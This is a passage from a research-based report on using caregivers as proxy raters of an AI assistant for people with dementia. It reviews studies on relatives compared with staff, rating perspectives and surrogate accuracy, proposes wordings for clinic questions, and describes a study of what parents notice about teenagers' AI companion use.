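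Contact also matters for opinions about how the mother feels, but it is harder to say how much is enough. *Measuring the reliability of proxy respondents in behavioural assessments* treats closeness and frequency of contact as the key considerations, because someone who often sees a patient has more episodes to draw on. Formal guidance rarely sets a minimum, and most of the documents Lapin and colleagues compared describe the proxy only broadly, for example as a caregiver or family member. The Quality of Life in Alzheimer's Disease scale (QoL-AD), a 13-question form, is stricter. The proxy should live with the patient or spend every day with them, so on a literal reading a daughter who visits most evenings would not qualify.

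It would be a mistake to choose a caregiver by hours of contact alone, because more contact doesn't guarantee a better judge. In *Exploring self-report and proxy-report quality-of-life measures for people living with dementia*, a study of 50 English care homes, relatives had to visit only once a fortnight, while the staff member was usually the resident's key worker. Yet relatives' ratings on the EQ-5D health questionnaire correlated with the residents' own at 0.45, and staff ratings at only 0.18. The first figure comes from 81 residents and the second from 377, and residents with regular visitors may differ from the rest.

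### Relatives and staff

Relatives and staff also judge by different standards. In *Comparing proxy rated quality of life of people living with dementia*, Robertson, Cooper and colleagues (2019) collected 1,056 pairs of quality-of-life ratings, one from a relative and one from a staff member, for residents of 86 English care homes. The median ratings were close, at 104 from staff and 101 from relatives on a scale from 31 to 124, but the two ratings of the same resident correlated at only 0.35. When asked for one overall rating, 28% of relatives and 10.7% of staff called the resident's quality of life poor.

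The researchers interviewed 12 relatives and 12 staff to find out why. Although the questionnaire asked for the resident's point of view, relatives tended to compare the resident with the person they had known before the dementia or the move into care. One niece, remembering how the man used to be, thought he had "no life at all". Staff tended to equate a good life with good care, and one son complained that they were confusing quality of care with quality of life. A nurse admitted that thinking a resident had a poor life upset her, because it made her wonder whether she was doing something wrong.

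An earlier review by the same team found almost no average difference between staff and relatives' ratings. Robertson, Cooper and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy rated quality of life of care home residents with dementia*, pooled four studies and got a standardised mean difference of 0.06 (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.19), which would be just over one point on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 20. The review's stated sample of 1,290 is the number of ratings, 683 from staff and 607 from relatives, so there were far fewer residents. Three of the four studies also measured how well staff and relatives agreed about individual residents and found weak to moderate agreement.

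A University of Tokyo survey seems to favour professionals over relatives. Sakka, Igarashi and colleagues (2020), in *Agreement Between Proxy-Rated and Self-Reported Quality of Life for Persons With Dementia*, used data from 382 people with dementia who received care at home, 248 relatives and 124 nurses. Nurses' ratings of quality of life correlated with the person's own at 0.35, and relatives' at 0.24. Both correlations are low, perhaps partly because the person answered four questions about mood and satisfaction while the proxies filled in a different six-question scale. The researchers conclude that nurses may be the better judges, but they report no test of the difference between the correlations. If 124 and 248 are the numbers of pairs, and the two groups are treated as independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in four.

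The review and the Tokyo survey are easy to reconcile. The review compared the average ratings of staff and relatives, while the survey measured how closely each group's answers followed the recipient's own. Two groups can give the same average rating even if only one of them gives higher ratings to the recipients who gave higher ratings themselves.

The Tokyo survey is harder to reconcile with the English care-home comparison, in which relatives' answers matched the residents' more closely than staff's did. The Tokyo nurses were in charge of the care of people living at home, while most of the English proxies were care-home key workers, and the English comparison covered health problems rather than mood. To settle the matter, researchers would have to study people in the same setting, give the same questionnaire to each person, a relative and a paid caregiver, and record how much time the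 relative and the paid caregiver each spent with the person.

RightTimePlaceCare, a study in eight European countries, has a large sample but does not separate these explanations. Römhild, Fleischer and colleagues (2018), in *Inter-rater agreement of the Quality of Life-Alzheimer’s Disease*, analysed its data on 1,330 people with dementia who had rated their own lives on the QoL-AD, which runs from 13 to 52. Family caregivers of the 854 people living at home gave ratings that averaged 4.7 points below the people's own. For the 476 people in institutions, staff ratings averaged only one point below. Relatives rated only people at home and staff rated only people in institutions, so the difference could come from the setting rather than from staff being better judges. Individual staff ratings also often differed from the resident's own by much more than the average, with about 95% falling between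 13.4 points below and 11.4 points above.

This evidence supports keeping the same caregiver throughout a review, but not a general preference for relatives or for staff. If a clinic asked relatives in March and staff in April about the residents in the 2019 English study, the share rated as having a "poor" quality of life would fall by more than half, even if nothing had changed for the residents. *Counting what counts*, a Canadian nursing-home study, used staff for every resident to keep the ratings consistent, because up to 35% of residents in some homes had no relative or friend who could answer. A clinic that can reach both should ask both and report their answers separately.

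### Spouses, adult children and parents

Caregivers' ratings also differ by their relationship to the person. Orgeta, Edwards and colleagues (2014), in *The use of the EQ-5D as a measure of health-related quality of life*, studied people with mild to moderate dementia living at home in the UK, most of whom were cared for by a spouse or adult child. On a scale where 1 is perfect health, people cared for by a spouse rated their own health at 0.75 on average, and those cared for by an adult child rated theirs at 0.74. Spouses rated the person's health at 0.61 on average, and adult children at 0.51. Spouses' ratings also agreed somewhat better with the person's own, with an intraclass correlation of 0.36 against 0.21 for adult children, though only 95 adult children took part.

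Some of the children's pessimism may have been accurate. Their parents were about six years older than the people cared for by spouses and needed more help with daily activities. While 84% of the parents reported no problems with washing and dressing, only 34% of the sons and daughters said the same about them, and the parents could easily have been wrong. Adult children also agreed with their parents about pain better than spouses agreed with their partners (kappa 0.38 against 0.20), so a spouse isn't the better choice for every question.

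In their care-home study, Robertson and colleagues also found that spouses gave higher ratings than other relatives. They suggest that a spouse has usually lived through the decline, while a son or daughter may be comparing the present with much older memories. Strain may also explain the difference. Conde Sala and colleagues (2010), in *Quality of life of patients with Alzheimer's disease*, found that adult children's more negative view was associated with greater burden, and that the link with burden and mental health was strongest among daughters. A spouse's kinder view may also be mistaken, since a husband who has adapted to each small loss may stop noticing the decline.

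With a child, the choice is more often between two parents, or between a parent and a teacher. These findings about dementia may not apply to children, and it is hard to predict whether a parent will report too many problems or too few. Parents of seriously ill children tend to report more problems than the children do, while parents in the general population tend to report fewer. It seems best to choose the adult who is present when the child uses the AI, which for a reading assistant used at school would be the teacher.

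The table lists contact, standards and possible gains. The standards for relatives and care-home staff come mostly from the interviews and suggestions above. The other standards and the entire last column are inferences.

| Caregiver | When they see the assistant in use | What they probably compare against | What they may gain from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spouse | Most of the day and night | Recent months of life together | Sleep, and fewer repeated questions |
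| Adult child | During visits | The parent as they were years ago | Reassurance while away, and some control from a distance |
| Parent | At home but not at school | Siblings, classmates, or the child before an illness | Free time, and reassurance when the child is ill |
| Care-home worker | During shifts, often while giving personal care | The quality of the care provided | Less work, and a sense of having done the job well |
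| Visiting nurse | Briefly, but at regular intervals | Clinical signs and other patients | Fewer calls between visits |

### Projection

Projection means reading one's own situation into someone else's. A daughter who is unhappy with her own life might rate her mother's life lower for that reason. Arons and colleagues tested this with the 175 pairs described earlier. Interviewers visited them at home up to three times over a year and questioned the person with dementia and the caregiver separately. Each caregiver gave their own opinion of the patient's health on a scale from 0 to 100, then rated their own health the same way. They also rated 13 parts of their own life, such as mood, friends and money, from poor to excellent. The researchers then looked for the parts that predicted the caregiver's rating of the patient's health.

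Apart from the modest correlation with the caregiver's own health described earlier, the caregiver's view of "life as a whole" had the clearest effect in the expected direction. A caregiver who rated it one step higher, say good rather than fair, rated the patient's health 5.8 points higher (confidence interval 1.8 to 9.7). For comparison, patients rated their own health about seven points higher on average than caregivers rated it. Each extra year of the caregiver's age added about 0.2 points, so a wife 20 years older than a daughter would be expected to give a rating about four points higher. The caregiver's mood made no detectable difference.

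These estimates should be treated cautiously because the researchers tested 15 characteristics at once, and one might well have passed the usual threshold for statistical significance by chance. When they repeated the analysis with the more concrete EQ-5D questions, only the association with age remained, and a new one appeared with the caregiver's ability to do things for fun.

Projection of this kind also cannot explain why caregivers usually give lower ratings than patients. Caregivers rated their own health at 79 on average, patients rated theirs at 73, and caregivers rated the patients at 65. If caregivers had only moved their answers towards their own health, they would have rated the patients above 73. Projection may help explain why one daughter gives a higher rating than another, but something else must lower the average, such as the comparison with the past.

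### Burden and distress

The usual explanation for low ratings is strain. When Römhild and colleagues searched the literature, burden was the caregiver characteristic that studies most often linked to disagreement, but their own results fit this explanation less well. For the families at home, they measured general burden with a standard questionnaire and, separately, how much the person's behavioural symptoms, such as agitation, distressed the caregiver. They then used both scores, the symptoms themselves and other characteristics to predict the person's self-rating minus the caregiver's rating.

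Caregivers with more general burden gave lower ratings relative to the self-ratings, and the gap grew by one point for every ten extra points of burden. But caregivers who were more distressed by symptoms gave higher ratings, and the gap narrowed by 1.4 points for every ten extra points of distress. Taken literally, these results mean that exhausted caregivers are too pessimistic, and that distress over symptoms goes with less pessimism.

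That reading is probably wrong. When the researchers analysed burden and distress separately, higher levels of each were associated with lower caregiver ratings. The association for distress reversed only when both measures were in the same model. The researchers attribute this to multicollinearity, meaning that the two measures are so closely correlated that a model can't reliably separate their effects. To estimate what distress adds, the model has to compare caregivers who have the same burden and whose relatives have the same symptoms, but who differ in distress. There are few such caregivers, and they may be unusual.

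A stressed caregiver's low rating may be partly accurate, because agitation and sleepless nights can make a mother's life worse as well as wear out the daughter caring for her. In an Australian study in the 2017 review, a staff member and a relative both rated each resident, but the researchers measured only the staff member's distress. On the QoL-AD, higher staff distress went with ratings 3.8 points lower from staff and 4.0 points lower from relatives. The relatives were very unlikely to be projecting the staff's distress, so that distress probably reflected something about the residents or the home. On a second questionnaire, the drop was 10.5 points for staff and 4.6 for relatives, so the staff's own distress may also have lowered their ratings, as Robertson and colleagues report.

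The recipient's own rating can also widen the gap. A mother who doesn't recognise her own difficulties may rate her life highly and resist help, and her resistance may exhaust her daughter. Greater burden would then be associated with a larger gap between their ratings even if the daughter's rating were right.

In any case, the effect is small. Two caregivers whose burden differs by one standard deviation (about 16 points) would differ by around 1.6 points in the size of the gap, and the researchers had decided beforehand that anything within three points was acceptable. Everything they measured about the caregivers and the people with dementia at home explained only 8% of the variation. The clinic therefore shouldn't dismiss the daughter's complaints just because she is tired.

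### When the assistant also helps the caregiver

Caregivers may themselves benefit from an AI assistant, which complicates their reviews of it more than it complicates general quality-of-life ratings. A daughter may sleep better because the assistant answers her mother's questions at night, worry less at work, or like being able to check from her office that her mother has eaten. She may then sincerely tell the clinic that the assistant helps her mother.

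She may also have chosen the assistant herself and want it to have been a good choice. *Challenges and Recommendations for Proxy Reporting in Aging Research* warns that people who see themselves as good caregivers tend to give answers that support this self-image and leave out what might threaten it. The nurse who hesitated over a low rating fits this description. But a personal stake doesn't always raise ratings. Relatives who help pay for a nursing home might be expected to defend it, yet in a Spanish study that Robertson and colleagues reviewed, they gave lower ratings than relatives who didn't contribute to the fees.

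Caregivers' reports of improvement need particular care. *Validity and Sensitivity to Change of a Self‐Report Quality of Life Measure* followed 58 patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder, for about five months. Caregivers reported improvement in several areas, including autonomy and feeling at home, but the patients' own answers did not change significantly. The caregivers may have noticed real progress that the patients missed, or they may have seen improvement because they hoped for it. Similarly, a daughter who says her mother has been calmer since the AI assistant was introduced may be noticing a real change or hoping for one.

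The clinic can ask the daughter four short questions about herself:

1. When were you last with her while she was using it?
2. How hard has looking after her been for you this past week?
3. What has the assistant changed for you, for better or worse?
4. If it made no difference to you, would you still want her to have it, and why?

These questions, and the ways of using them below, are inferences from the studies above, which concern ratings of health and quality of life. None of those studies tested an AI assistant.

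If the daughter's answer to the first question is "three weeks ago", the clinic should give little weight to her opinion of how her mother feels about the assistant. The second question helps the clinic interpret changes in her opinion. If her rating falls from eight to five in a week when she was ill and short of sleep, the clinic should check the pill box and ask the mother again before deciding that the assistant has got worse.

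The third and fourth questions separate the caregiver's relief from the recipient's benefit. Suppose the daughter says that she now sleeps through the night, and that she would want her mother to keep the assistant anyway because "I'd know she was all right". Both answers are about the daughter. If she says instead that her mother has stopped ringing the neighbours in a panic at three in the morning, she is describing a change in her mother that the neighbours can confirm. The clinic should record the sleep as a benefit to the caregiver and the end of the calls as a probable benefit to the recipient.

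A clinic that reviews many households can also compare them. In an invented example, 40 daughters rate how much the assistant helps their mothers. The 20 who report a lot of relief for themselves give it an average of eight out of ten, and the 20 who report little give it five. Missed tablets fall from four a week to two in both groups, so better use of medicines can't explain the three-point difference, but the daughters' own relief might. The mothers in the first group may also be happier in ways that a pill count doesn't measure, so the clinic would need the mothers' own answers, or reports of what the mothers did, before calling the difference bias.

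Relief for the caregiver is a good reason to keep an assistant that does the recipient no harm. It may also help the recipient indirectly if a rested daughter is more patient with her mother or stays longer. The clinic needs some sign of this, such as longer visits, before counting it as a benefit to the mother. If the mother dislikes the assistant and only the daughter gains, the clinic should not overlook that conflict because the daughter rates the assistant highly.

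Self-interest can also lead a caregiver to judge the help too harshly. The assistant in the kitchen told the mother to ring her daughter when she couldn't remember taking her tablet. That was sensible advice, but if the calls interrupt the daughter's meetings four times a week, she may say the assistant is useless. Her answer to the third question would show that she is complaining about the calls, and the clinic could arrange for someone else to take them.

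## Wording the question so that it is clear whose view is wanted

If a clinic asks a daughter "How does your mother feel about the assistant?", she can honestly give either the answer she expects her mother would give or her own view. She may expect her mother to call it a great help, but think herself that it makes her mother anxious. The clinic can't tell from the form which of these she reported.

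A caregiver can answer as they think the recipient would, which is the proxy-patient perspective, or give their own view, which is the proxy-proxy perspective. Pickard and Knight drew this distinction in 2005, in a framework that came out of cancer research. They also named two gaps. The intra-proxy gap is the difference between one caregiver's two answers, and the inter-rater gap is the difference between a caregiver's answer and the recipient's own.

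In the earlier example, the mother gave the assistant eight out of ten and her daughter thought five was more accurate. Suppose the clinic had also asked the daughter what her mother would say, and she had answered seven. The intra-proxy gap would then be two points, and her prediction would be only one point below her mother's actual answer. So the daughter knew roughly how her mother would answer and thought that answer was too high. If she had predicted five, she would have been wrong about what her mother would say.

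### How common questionnaires put the question

The main dementia questionnaires differ in whose view they ask for. In the DEMQOL, a quality-of-life interview, caregivers are told to give the answer they think their relative would give. The EQ-5D has one version that asks for that answer and another, called proxy-proxy, that asks for the caregiver's own view. According to Dagne and colleagues, its developer, EuroQol, now supplies only the proxy-proxy version and lets researchers reword it with permission. The ASCOT, a questionnaire about social care, asks caregivers for both views.

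Specialists disagree about the QoL-AD, the most widely used questionnaire. *Understanding the influence of different proxy perspectives* classes it as proxy-proxy, because relatives completing the family version are told to rate the situation as they see it. Ng, Doherty and colleagues (2026), in *Carers’ interpretation of the recall period and perspective-taking*, list it among questionnaires that offer only the proxy-patient perspective. The wording of the question is also unclear. Arons and colleagues wanted caregivers' own opinions and asked how they would value the person's mood, energy or memory, but a caregiver could easily take that as a request to speak for the person.

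Researchers who want the same perspective may ask for it very differently. Some of the 12 studies in the review *Proxy reporting in health* gave caregivers one short instruction, while others told them to put themselves in the patient's shoes, and one added that they should forget themselves. A clinic that borrows a questionnaire therefore needs to read the instructions word for word, because its name doesn't show whose view it collects.

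### The pooled evidence

Engel and colleagues tested whether the perspective matters in their 2024 meta-analysis, *Understanding the influence of different proxy perspectives*. They took 635 comparisons of average scores from 96 studies in which people with dementia and their proxies filled in the same quality-of-life questionnaire. The table gives the standardised mean differences, with the number of comparisons in brackets. A positive figure means people with dementia rated their own quality of life higher than their proxies did.

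| Stage of dementia | Proxy's own opinion (proxy-proxy) | As the person would answer (proxy-patient) |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.532 (501) | 0.250 (62) |
| Mild | 0.389 (26) | −0.085 (3) |
| Moderate | 0.736 (24) | −0.128 (2) |
| Severe | 1.277 (4) | 0.534 (1) |

On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 20, the overall gap would be about 11 points when proxies gave their own opinion and five when they answered as the person would. The confidence intervals, 0.456 to 0.609 and 0.116 to 0.384 standard deviations, do not overlap. In the other 72 comparisons, the researchers had not made clear whose view they wanted, and the gap was 0.594 standard deviations, or about 12 points.

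Person-by-person agreement was also higher with the proxy-patient perspective, but the evidence is weaker. Only six studies reported an intraclass correlation, which averaged 0.36 (0.23 to 0.49) when proxies answered as they thought the person would and 0.26 (0.17 to 0.35) when they gave their own opinion. Both averages indicate poor agreement, and the intervals overlap.

The gap in proxies' own opinions widens steadily as dementia advances. The proxy-patient figures by stage come from only six comparisons, so they can't show a trend. Engel and colleagues suggest that people in the early stages may judge their own lives more harshly than their proxies expect, because they are aware of what they are losing. They may be right, but a result from five comparisons is too uncertain to need an explanation.

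### Why the difference may be smaller than it looks

Nearly all of these studies used a single perspective, usually the one built into the questionnaire. By the review's counts, versions of the QoL-AD accounted for 478 of the 501 proxy-proxy comparisons, and versions of the DEMQOL accounted for 36 of the 62 proxy-patient ones. The main result is therefore largely a comparison of the QoL-AD with the DEMQOL, and those questionnaires differ in much more than perspective.

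The QoL-AD is the best place to look for an effect of wording alone, because some researchers used it with the proxy-patient perspective. On its 13-item form, scored from 13 to 52, the average gap was 4.30 points under that perspective and 4.18 under the usual one, so the proxy-patient wording did not narrow the gap, although the 4.30 comes from only three studies. On the EQ-5D-3L, the older version with three answers to each question, the gap was smaller under the proxy-patient perspective (0.08, compared with 0.17), but the 0.08 comes from just two studies.

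Averaging can also hide errors that run in opposite directions. If proxies in one study score half a standard deviation too high and those in another score half a standard deviation too low, the average gap is zero. On the DEMQOL, proxies gave higher scores than the people with dementia did (94.3 against 92.2), which almost never happened on other questionnaires. Such cancelling partly explains the 0.250 but hardly affects the 0.532, because proxies who gave their own opinion nearly always scored lower than the person did.

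The confidence intervals are probably also too narrow. Engel and colleagues treated total scores, single-topic scores and scores from repeat visits as separate comparisons, so the same person can be counted several times.

I would not rely on the suggestion in the review that relatives are better than paid caregivers at imagining the person's answer. The gaps were nearly identical, at 0.228 for relatives and 0.232 for paid caregivers, and the second figure comes from only eight comparisons.

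### Trying both wordings on the same caregivers

Much better evidence comes from studies that asked the same caregiver both questions about the same person, using the same questionnaire, so that only the wording changed. The meta-analysis found two such studies.

Bosboom, Alfonso and colleagues (2012), in *Quality of life in Alzheimer's disease*, studied 80 people with mild or moderate Alzheimer's disease who lived at home, and their 80 family caregivers. Leontjevas, Teerenstra and colleagues (2016), in *Quality of life assessments in nursing homes*, used the EQ-5D-3L. Hutchinson, Khadka and colleagues (2024), in *Examining interrater agreement between self-report and proxy-report responses*, used the QOL-ACC, a questionnaire for older people in care, with 63 residents of Australian care homes and a family member of each.

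| Study and scale | Recipient's own answer | Caregiver answering as the recipient would | Caregiver's own opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bosboom and colleagues, QoL-AD (13 to 52) | 34.7 | 32.1 | 29.5 |
| Leontjevas and colleagues, EQ-5D-3L (1 is full health) | 0.609 | 0.555 | 0.492 |
| Hutchinson and colleagues, QOL-ACC (1 is full quality of life) | 0.768 | 0.642 | 0.666 |

In the study by Bosboom and colleagues, caregivers' own opinions were 5.2 points below the patients' ratings, and their predictions of those ratings were 2.6 points below. About half of the 5.2-point gap was a difference of opinion that the caregivers knew about, and the rest was a mistake about what the patient would say. The EQ-5D-3L scores that Leontjevas and colleagues collected in nursing homes divide in much the same way. But on their single scale from 0 to 100, all three averages fell between 64 and 66, so the wording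 made almost no difference.

The Australian result fits the theory poorly. On average, family members' predictions were slightly further from the residents' answers than their own opinions were, though the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.10). However, person-by-person agreement was slightly better for the predictions, with a coefficient of 0.557 compared with 0.507, where 1 is perfect agreement. Eleven of the 63 family members rarely or never visited, and a third of residents had no cognitive impairment, so the sample differs from the other two in ways that might matter.

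The order of the questions could also affect these comparisons. Hutchinson and colleagues always asked for the family member's own opinion first. Egan (2019) in effect did the same in *DO INTRA-PROXY GAPS EMERGE WHEN FAMILY CAREGIVERS ASSESS QOL FROM DIFFERENT PERSPECTIVES?*, where 36 dementia caregivers first completed the QoL-AD with no prompt about perspective, then completed it again as they imagined the recipient would. They gave higher scores the second time on 11 of the 13 topics. People who are asked the same question again in different words may assume that they ought to change their answer. Egan compared the caregivers' answers only with each other, so the higher scores don't show that the caregivers had come closer to the truth.

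A caregiver can also carry the same assumption into both answers. In *Apathy and health-related quality of life in nursing home residents* (2018), professional caregivers rated the quality of life of 521 residents, both from their own perspective and as they thought the resident would. They gave lower ratings to more apathetic residents, meaning those who showed less interest and initiative, and the link was almost equally strong under each wording. The residents' own ratings showed no significant link with apathy. Staff apparently assumed that listless residents were unhappy, even when asked to answer as the resident would. A daughter who assumes that her mother's silence after a reminder means resentment will probably do so in both answers.

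I think the proxy-patient wording usually brings answers closer to the recipient's own, but by less than the meta-analysis implies, and the proxy is still guessing. The effect may also depend on the topic. Ng and colleagues cite cancer studies in which this wording gave better agreement on emotional functioning and diarrhoea, while asking for the proxy's own opinion gave better agreement on thinking and everyday roles.

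### How well relatives predict choices

The proxy-patient perspective closely resembles substituted judgement in medical ethics. When a patient can't decide about treatment and has left no instructions, the relative who decides for them (the surrogate) is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen. Researchers have tested how well surrogates do this.

The standard estimate of how well surrogates predict patients' choices comes from Shalowitz and colleagues' 2006 meta-analysis of 16 studies. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes how those studies worked. Researchers gave patients hypothetical scenarios, such as a coma after a major stroke, and asked whether they would want treatments such as a ventilator or resuscitation. Each surrogate separately predicted the patient's choices. Altogether, 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs gave 19,526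 paired answers to 151 scenarios.

Surrogates were right 68% of the time (confidence interval 63% to 72%), according to the summary in *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults*. They were right 79% of the time about scenarios involving the patient's current health, but only 58% about scenarios involving dementia. Random guessing on a yes-or-no choice would be right 50% of the time.

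Surrogates can match patients' choices often and still be poor at predicting them. In a later study of stroke scenarios, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, surrogates matched patients' choices 76.5% of the time overall, but kappa never rose above 0.18. In the first scenario, which offered a drug that dissolves clots, 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, and surrogates predicted correctly for 192 of the 200. Someone who had never met the patients would have been right for 195 by guessing "yes" every time.

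Most of the evidence suggests that talking to the patient beforehand does not help relatives predict the patient's wishes. Shalowitz and colleagues found no improvement from a single informal conversation. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, reports earlier findings that such talks mainly make surrogates less likely to say they don't know. If so, conversation may increase confidence more than accuracy.

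Two older studies in the review *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* did find a benefit from discussion. In one, with 50 pairs, prior discussion of preferences was associated with a 29% increase in accuracy. But in the same study, not going to church was associated with a 34% increase, which makes me suspect chance played a part in both figures. In the other, with 60 pairs, surrogates who had listened to the patient discuss values with a researcher predicted more accurately than those who had not.

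More than 90% of the scenarios in the meta-analysis concerned treatment to save or prolong life, so the clinic can't use the 68% to estimate how often the daughter would be right about a tablet reminder. She has an advantage over those surrogates because she can watch her mother react to something that is really happening. But they were predicting the choices of people who could still think about a future illness, whereas her mother's preferences may have changed with the dementia. "What would your mother want?" is a bad question because the daughter may answer for the woman she knew ten years ago, and the clinic wants to know about her mother as she is now.

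While her mother can still discuss it, the daughter could ask about particular messages ("Did you mind it telling you to ring me?") and write down the replies. No one has shown that this improves later predictions, but it would give her something to base them on.

### Caregivers who drift from the perspective

A well-worded question doesn't guarantee that the caregiver will answer from the requested perspective. Ng and colleagues asked 19 people caring for someone with dementia to think aloud as they filled in a nine-question form on health and wellbeing. The instructions were to choose the response they thought best described the person in the last seven days, but didn't specify whose perspective to take. All 19 drew on their own observations and opinions, and nearly half also imagined what the person would say, sometimes while disagreeing with it. A clinic that saw only the completed forms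 would have had a mixture of the two perspectives and no way to separate them.

Clear instructions help only partly. Dagne and colleagues cite two studies in which proxies switched perspective unintentionally unless reminded. In *What Family Caregivers Think and Feel When Proxy Assessing from Different Perspectives*, Egan interviewed the same 36 caregivers afterwards and also found spontaneous shifts in perspective. The relatives in the English care-home interviews described earlier had shifted in the same way.

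Some caregivers misunderstand whose view is wanted. In the survey by Dagne and colleagues, one carer for a person with multiple sclerosis took "imagining yourself in their shoes" to mean the shoes of the health professionals. The word "their" was ambiguous, and a specific phrase such as "your mother's shoes" would have prevented the mistake.

Others understand the instruction but can't follow it or don't think they should. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate’s decision-making is inadequate* summarises a study in which 78% of surrogates gave more weight to the patient's wellbeing than to the patient's preferences. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, five of 26 experienced surrogates had no use for a computer prediction of the patient's choice because they based their decisions on the patient's best interests. One carer in the survey by Dagne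 and colleagues tried to imagine their husband's experience but couldn't. Another avoided speaking for their father, who had dementia, because he got angry when anyone answered for him.

The same survey asked carers which perspective was most useful when they talked to health professionals. Among 29 who answered about pain in dementia, 11 preferred to answer as the person would, seven preferred to give their own view, and ten said either would do. For physical function, 13 of 33 said either, and the rest divided almost evenly. These are small groups of volunteers, but the clinic has no reason from these results to think that most daughters would naturally choose the perspective it had in mind.

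Some evidence supports giving relatives an explicit instruction. An earlier systematic review of surrogate decisions, cited in the life-story study, found that relatives made better predictions when researchers specifically told them to use substituted judgement. *Reliability of health-related quality-of-life assessments made by older adults and significant others* provides a good model. Nurses told proxies to give the rating they thought the older adult would give, not their own view, and interviewed the two in separate rooms so that neither could hear the other's answers.

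### Two questions for the daughter

The clinic can ask the daughter for both views if it uses a separate question for each. *Developing a proxy version of the Adult social care outcome toolkit (ASCOT)* reports that caregivers understood the two perspectives and found the questionnaire more acceptable when it asked for both. They could say what they believed without having to pretend that the person agreed with them.

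The questions below could be used for the kitchen assistant. They are adapted from the health questionnaires above, and no one has tested them on AI help.

| Whose view | Question |
|---|---|
| The daughter's own | "Since last Sunday, how do *you* think the reminders have been for your mother? Please give your own opinion, even if she would disagree." |
| The mother's, as the daughter imagines it | "If we asked *your mother* today, how would she say the reminders have been since last Sunday? Please give the answer she would give now, even if you disagree with it." |

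Both questions should offer the same answers, such as "all right", "she minded a little", "she minded a lot" and "I can't tell". Without the last option, a daughter who has no idea will guess, and unsure caregivers seem to favour the middle of a scale. If the mother can still answer, her own question should offer matching choices.

Naming a day is a precaution, because carers may draw on other times when they answer. The carers Ng and colleagues interviewed kept to the seven-day period fairly well for things they could see. For less visible matters, they brought in events or things the person had said from before the week began. When asked whether there had been any variation, some described change from the person's "new normal" instead of ups and downs during the week.

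The clinic should choose which answer to use according to its purpose, as both Engel and colleagues and Dagne and colleagues recommend. It should use the second question to replace a view that the mother can no longer give, and label the result as the daughter's guess. It should use the first question to add to an answer that the mother has given herself.

Neither question works for matters of fact. The mother may firmly but wrongly believe that she takes all her tablets without help, as many people with dementia do. If the clinic asks "Would your mother say she took her tablets?", a daughter who answers accurately will say yes, and the clinic will record a false belief. To find out whether the mother took her tablets, the clinic should ask the daughter what was in the pill box.

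When the daughter's two answers differ, the direction matters. If she thinks her mother minded the reminders a lot but would say they were all right, the daughter may have seen distress that her mother has forgotten, or she may dislike the assistant herself, so the clinic should ask what she saw. It is more worrying if the daughter thinks the reminders were all right but that her mother would say she minded them a lot, because the daughter is then reporting an objection she doesn't share. If the form had asked only "Is your mother getting on well with it?", the daughter would probably have ticked yes.

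Identical answers are harder to interpret, because the daughter may believe she and her mother agree, or she may have given her own opinion twice. The clinic can follow the second question with "What makes you think she would say that?" If the daughter answers, "She told me on Tuesday to take it away," she is reporting what her mother said. If she answers, "Well, I'd hate being nagged like that," she has gone back to giving her own view, and the clinic should ask the question again.

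Caregivers switch between their own view and the other person's without noticing, so the form should state whose view is wanted in every question, not only at the top. The clinic should ask the two questions in the same order at each review of one household. If it reviews many households, it can ask for the daughter's own view first in half of them and her mother's first in the other half, then check whether the order changes the answers. It should record the exact wording of the question beside each answer, so that anyone comparing March with April knows whose view each answer was meant to give.

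## Deciding what the caregiver sees of the AI conversation

Even a well-worded question gets a poor answer if the caregiver knows little about what the assistant does. Caregivers may be judging from a general impression, visible after-effects such as an empty pill compartment, a summary or alert from the product, or the full transcript.

Suppose one night the mother tells the assistant how much she misses her late husband, and the conversation calms her enough to sleep. If the daughter relies on her general impression, she won't know about this, because her mother never mentions it and it leaves no visible sign. A weekly summary might list "relationships" as a topic. Only the transcript contains the conversation, and the mother may not want her daughter to read it.

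| Basis for the verdict | What it reveals | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| General impression | Whether the caregiver is content with the arrangement | Which conversations, if any, the impression comes from |
| Visible after-effects | What the recipient did, such as taking a tablet or staying up late | The advice itself, and any conversation that changed nothing visible |
| Summary or alert | The broad subject, or a sign of serious danger | The words on both sides, and every problem the product doesn't look for |
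| Full transcript | The exact advice, its tone and how often the recipient asked | How the recipient felt, what they did next, and anything they deleted |

### What parents notice and what they miss

The best evidence on what caregivers miss concerns teenagers and AI companions, which are systems for open-ended social, emotional or romantic conversation. *What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops and colleagues, 2026) compares how parents and teenagers write about these companions on Reddit. The researchers collected 3.2 million posts from six parenting forums and two teenage ones, dated January 2023 to July 2026. They used a keyword search and a language model to narrow these to 1,628 posts about young people using AI for company, comfort, roleplay or romance, of which 1,489 came from teenage forums and only 139 from parenting forums. A second model sorted the posts by subject, and the researchers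 checked its sorting against their own for 100 posts.

| What the post mentions | Teenage forums | Parenting forums |
|---|---|---|
| Use for emotional support or advice | 31% | 19% |
| Romantic or sexual use | 25% | 36% |
| Emotional support as a benefit | 27% | 5% |
| Sexual or age-inappropriate content as a risk | 6% | 47% |
| Attachment or dependence as a risk | 19% | 16% |

Berkane and colleagues attribute the differences to what someone outside the conversation can see. Parents can notice hours of late-night use without reading the chat, so they raise dependence nearly as often as teenagers do. They can't notice explicit messages that way, but those messages stand out when a parent reads the log. Parents tend to miss a teenager's complaint about a quarrel with a friend, because nothing outside the chat reveals it and it looks like any other exchange in the log.

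Other results fit this explanation. Parents named a companion product in 24% of their posts, compared with 49% for teenagers. The one companion app that parents named more often than teenagers did, PolyBuzz, usually came up because a parent had just found it on a child's phone. Parents mostly described restricting use (39% of posts) or supervising it (37%), usually by reading chat logs. Only 3% of posts described joining in.

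The posters were not matched families, though, and the study did not measure what any parent saw. The parents were writing about children of all ages, some very young, and had chosen to post, often after a discovery or a crisis. A father who finds that a chatbot gave his son sensible advice about a quarrel has little reason to ask strangers for help, so parents' posts would focus on sexual content even if parents saw everything. The 5% is also only seven posts, and the model's labels for which posts named emotional support as a benefit agreed only moderately with the researchers' labels (kappa 0.57).

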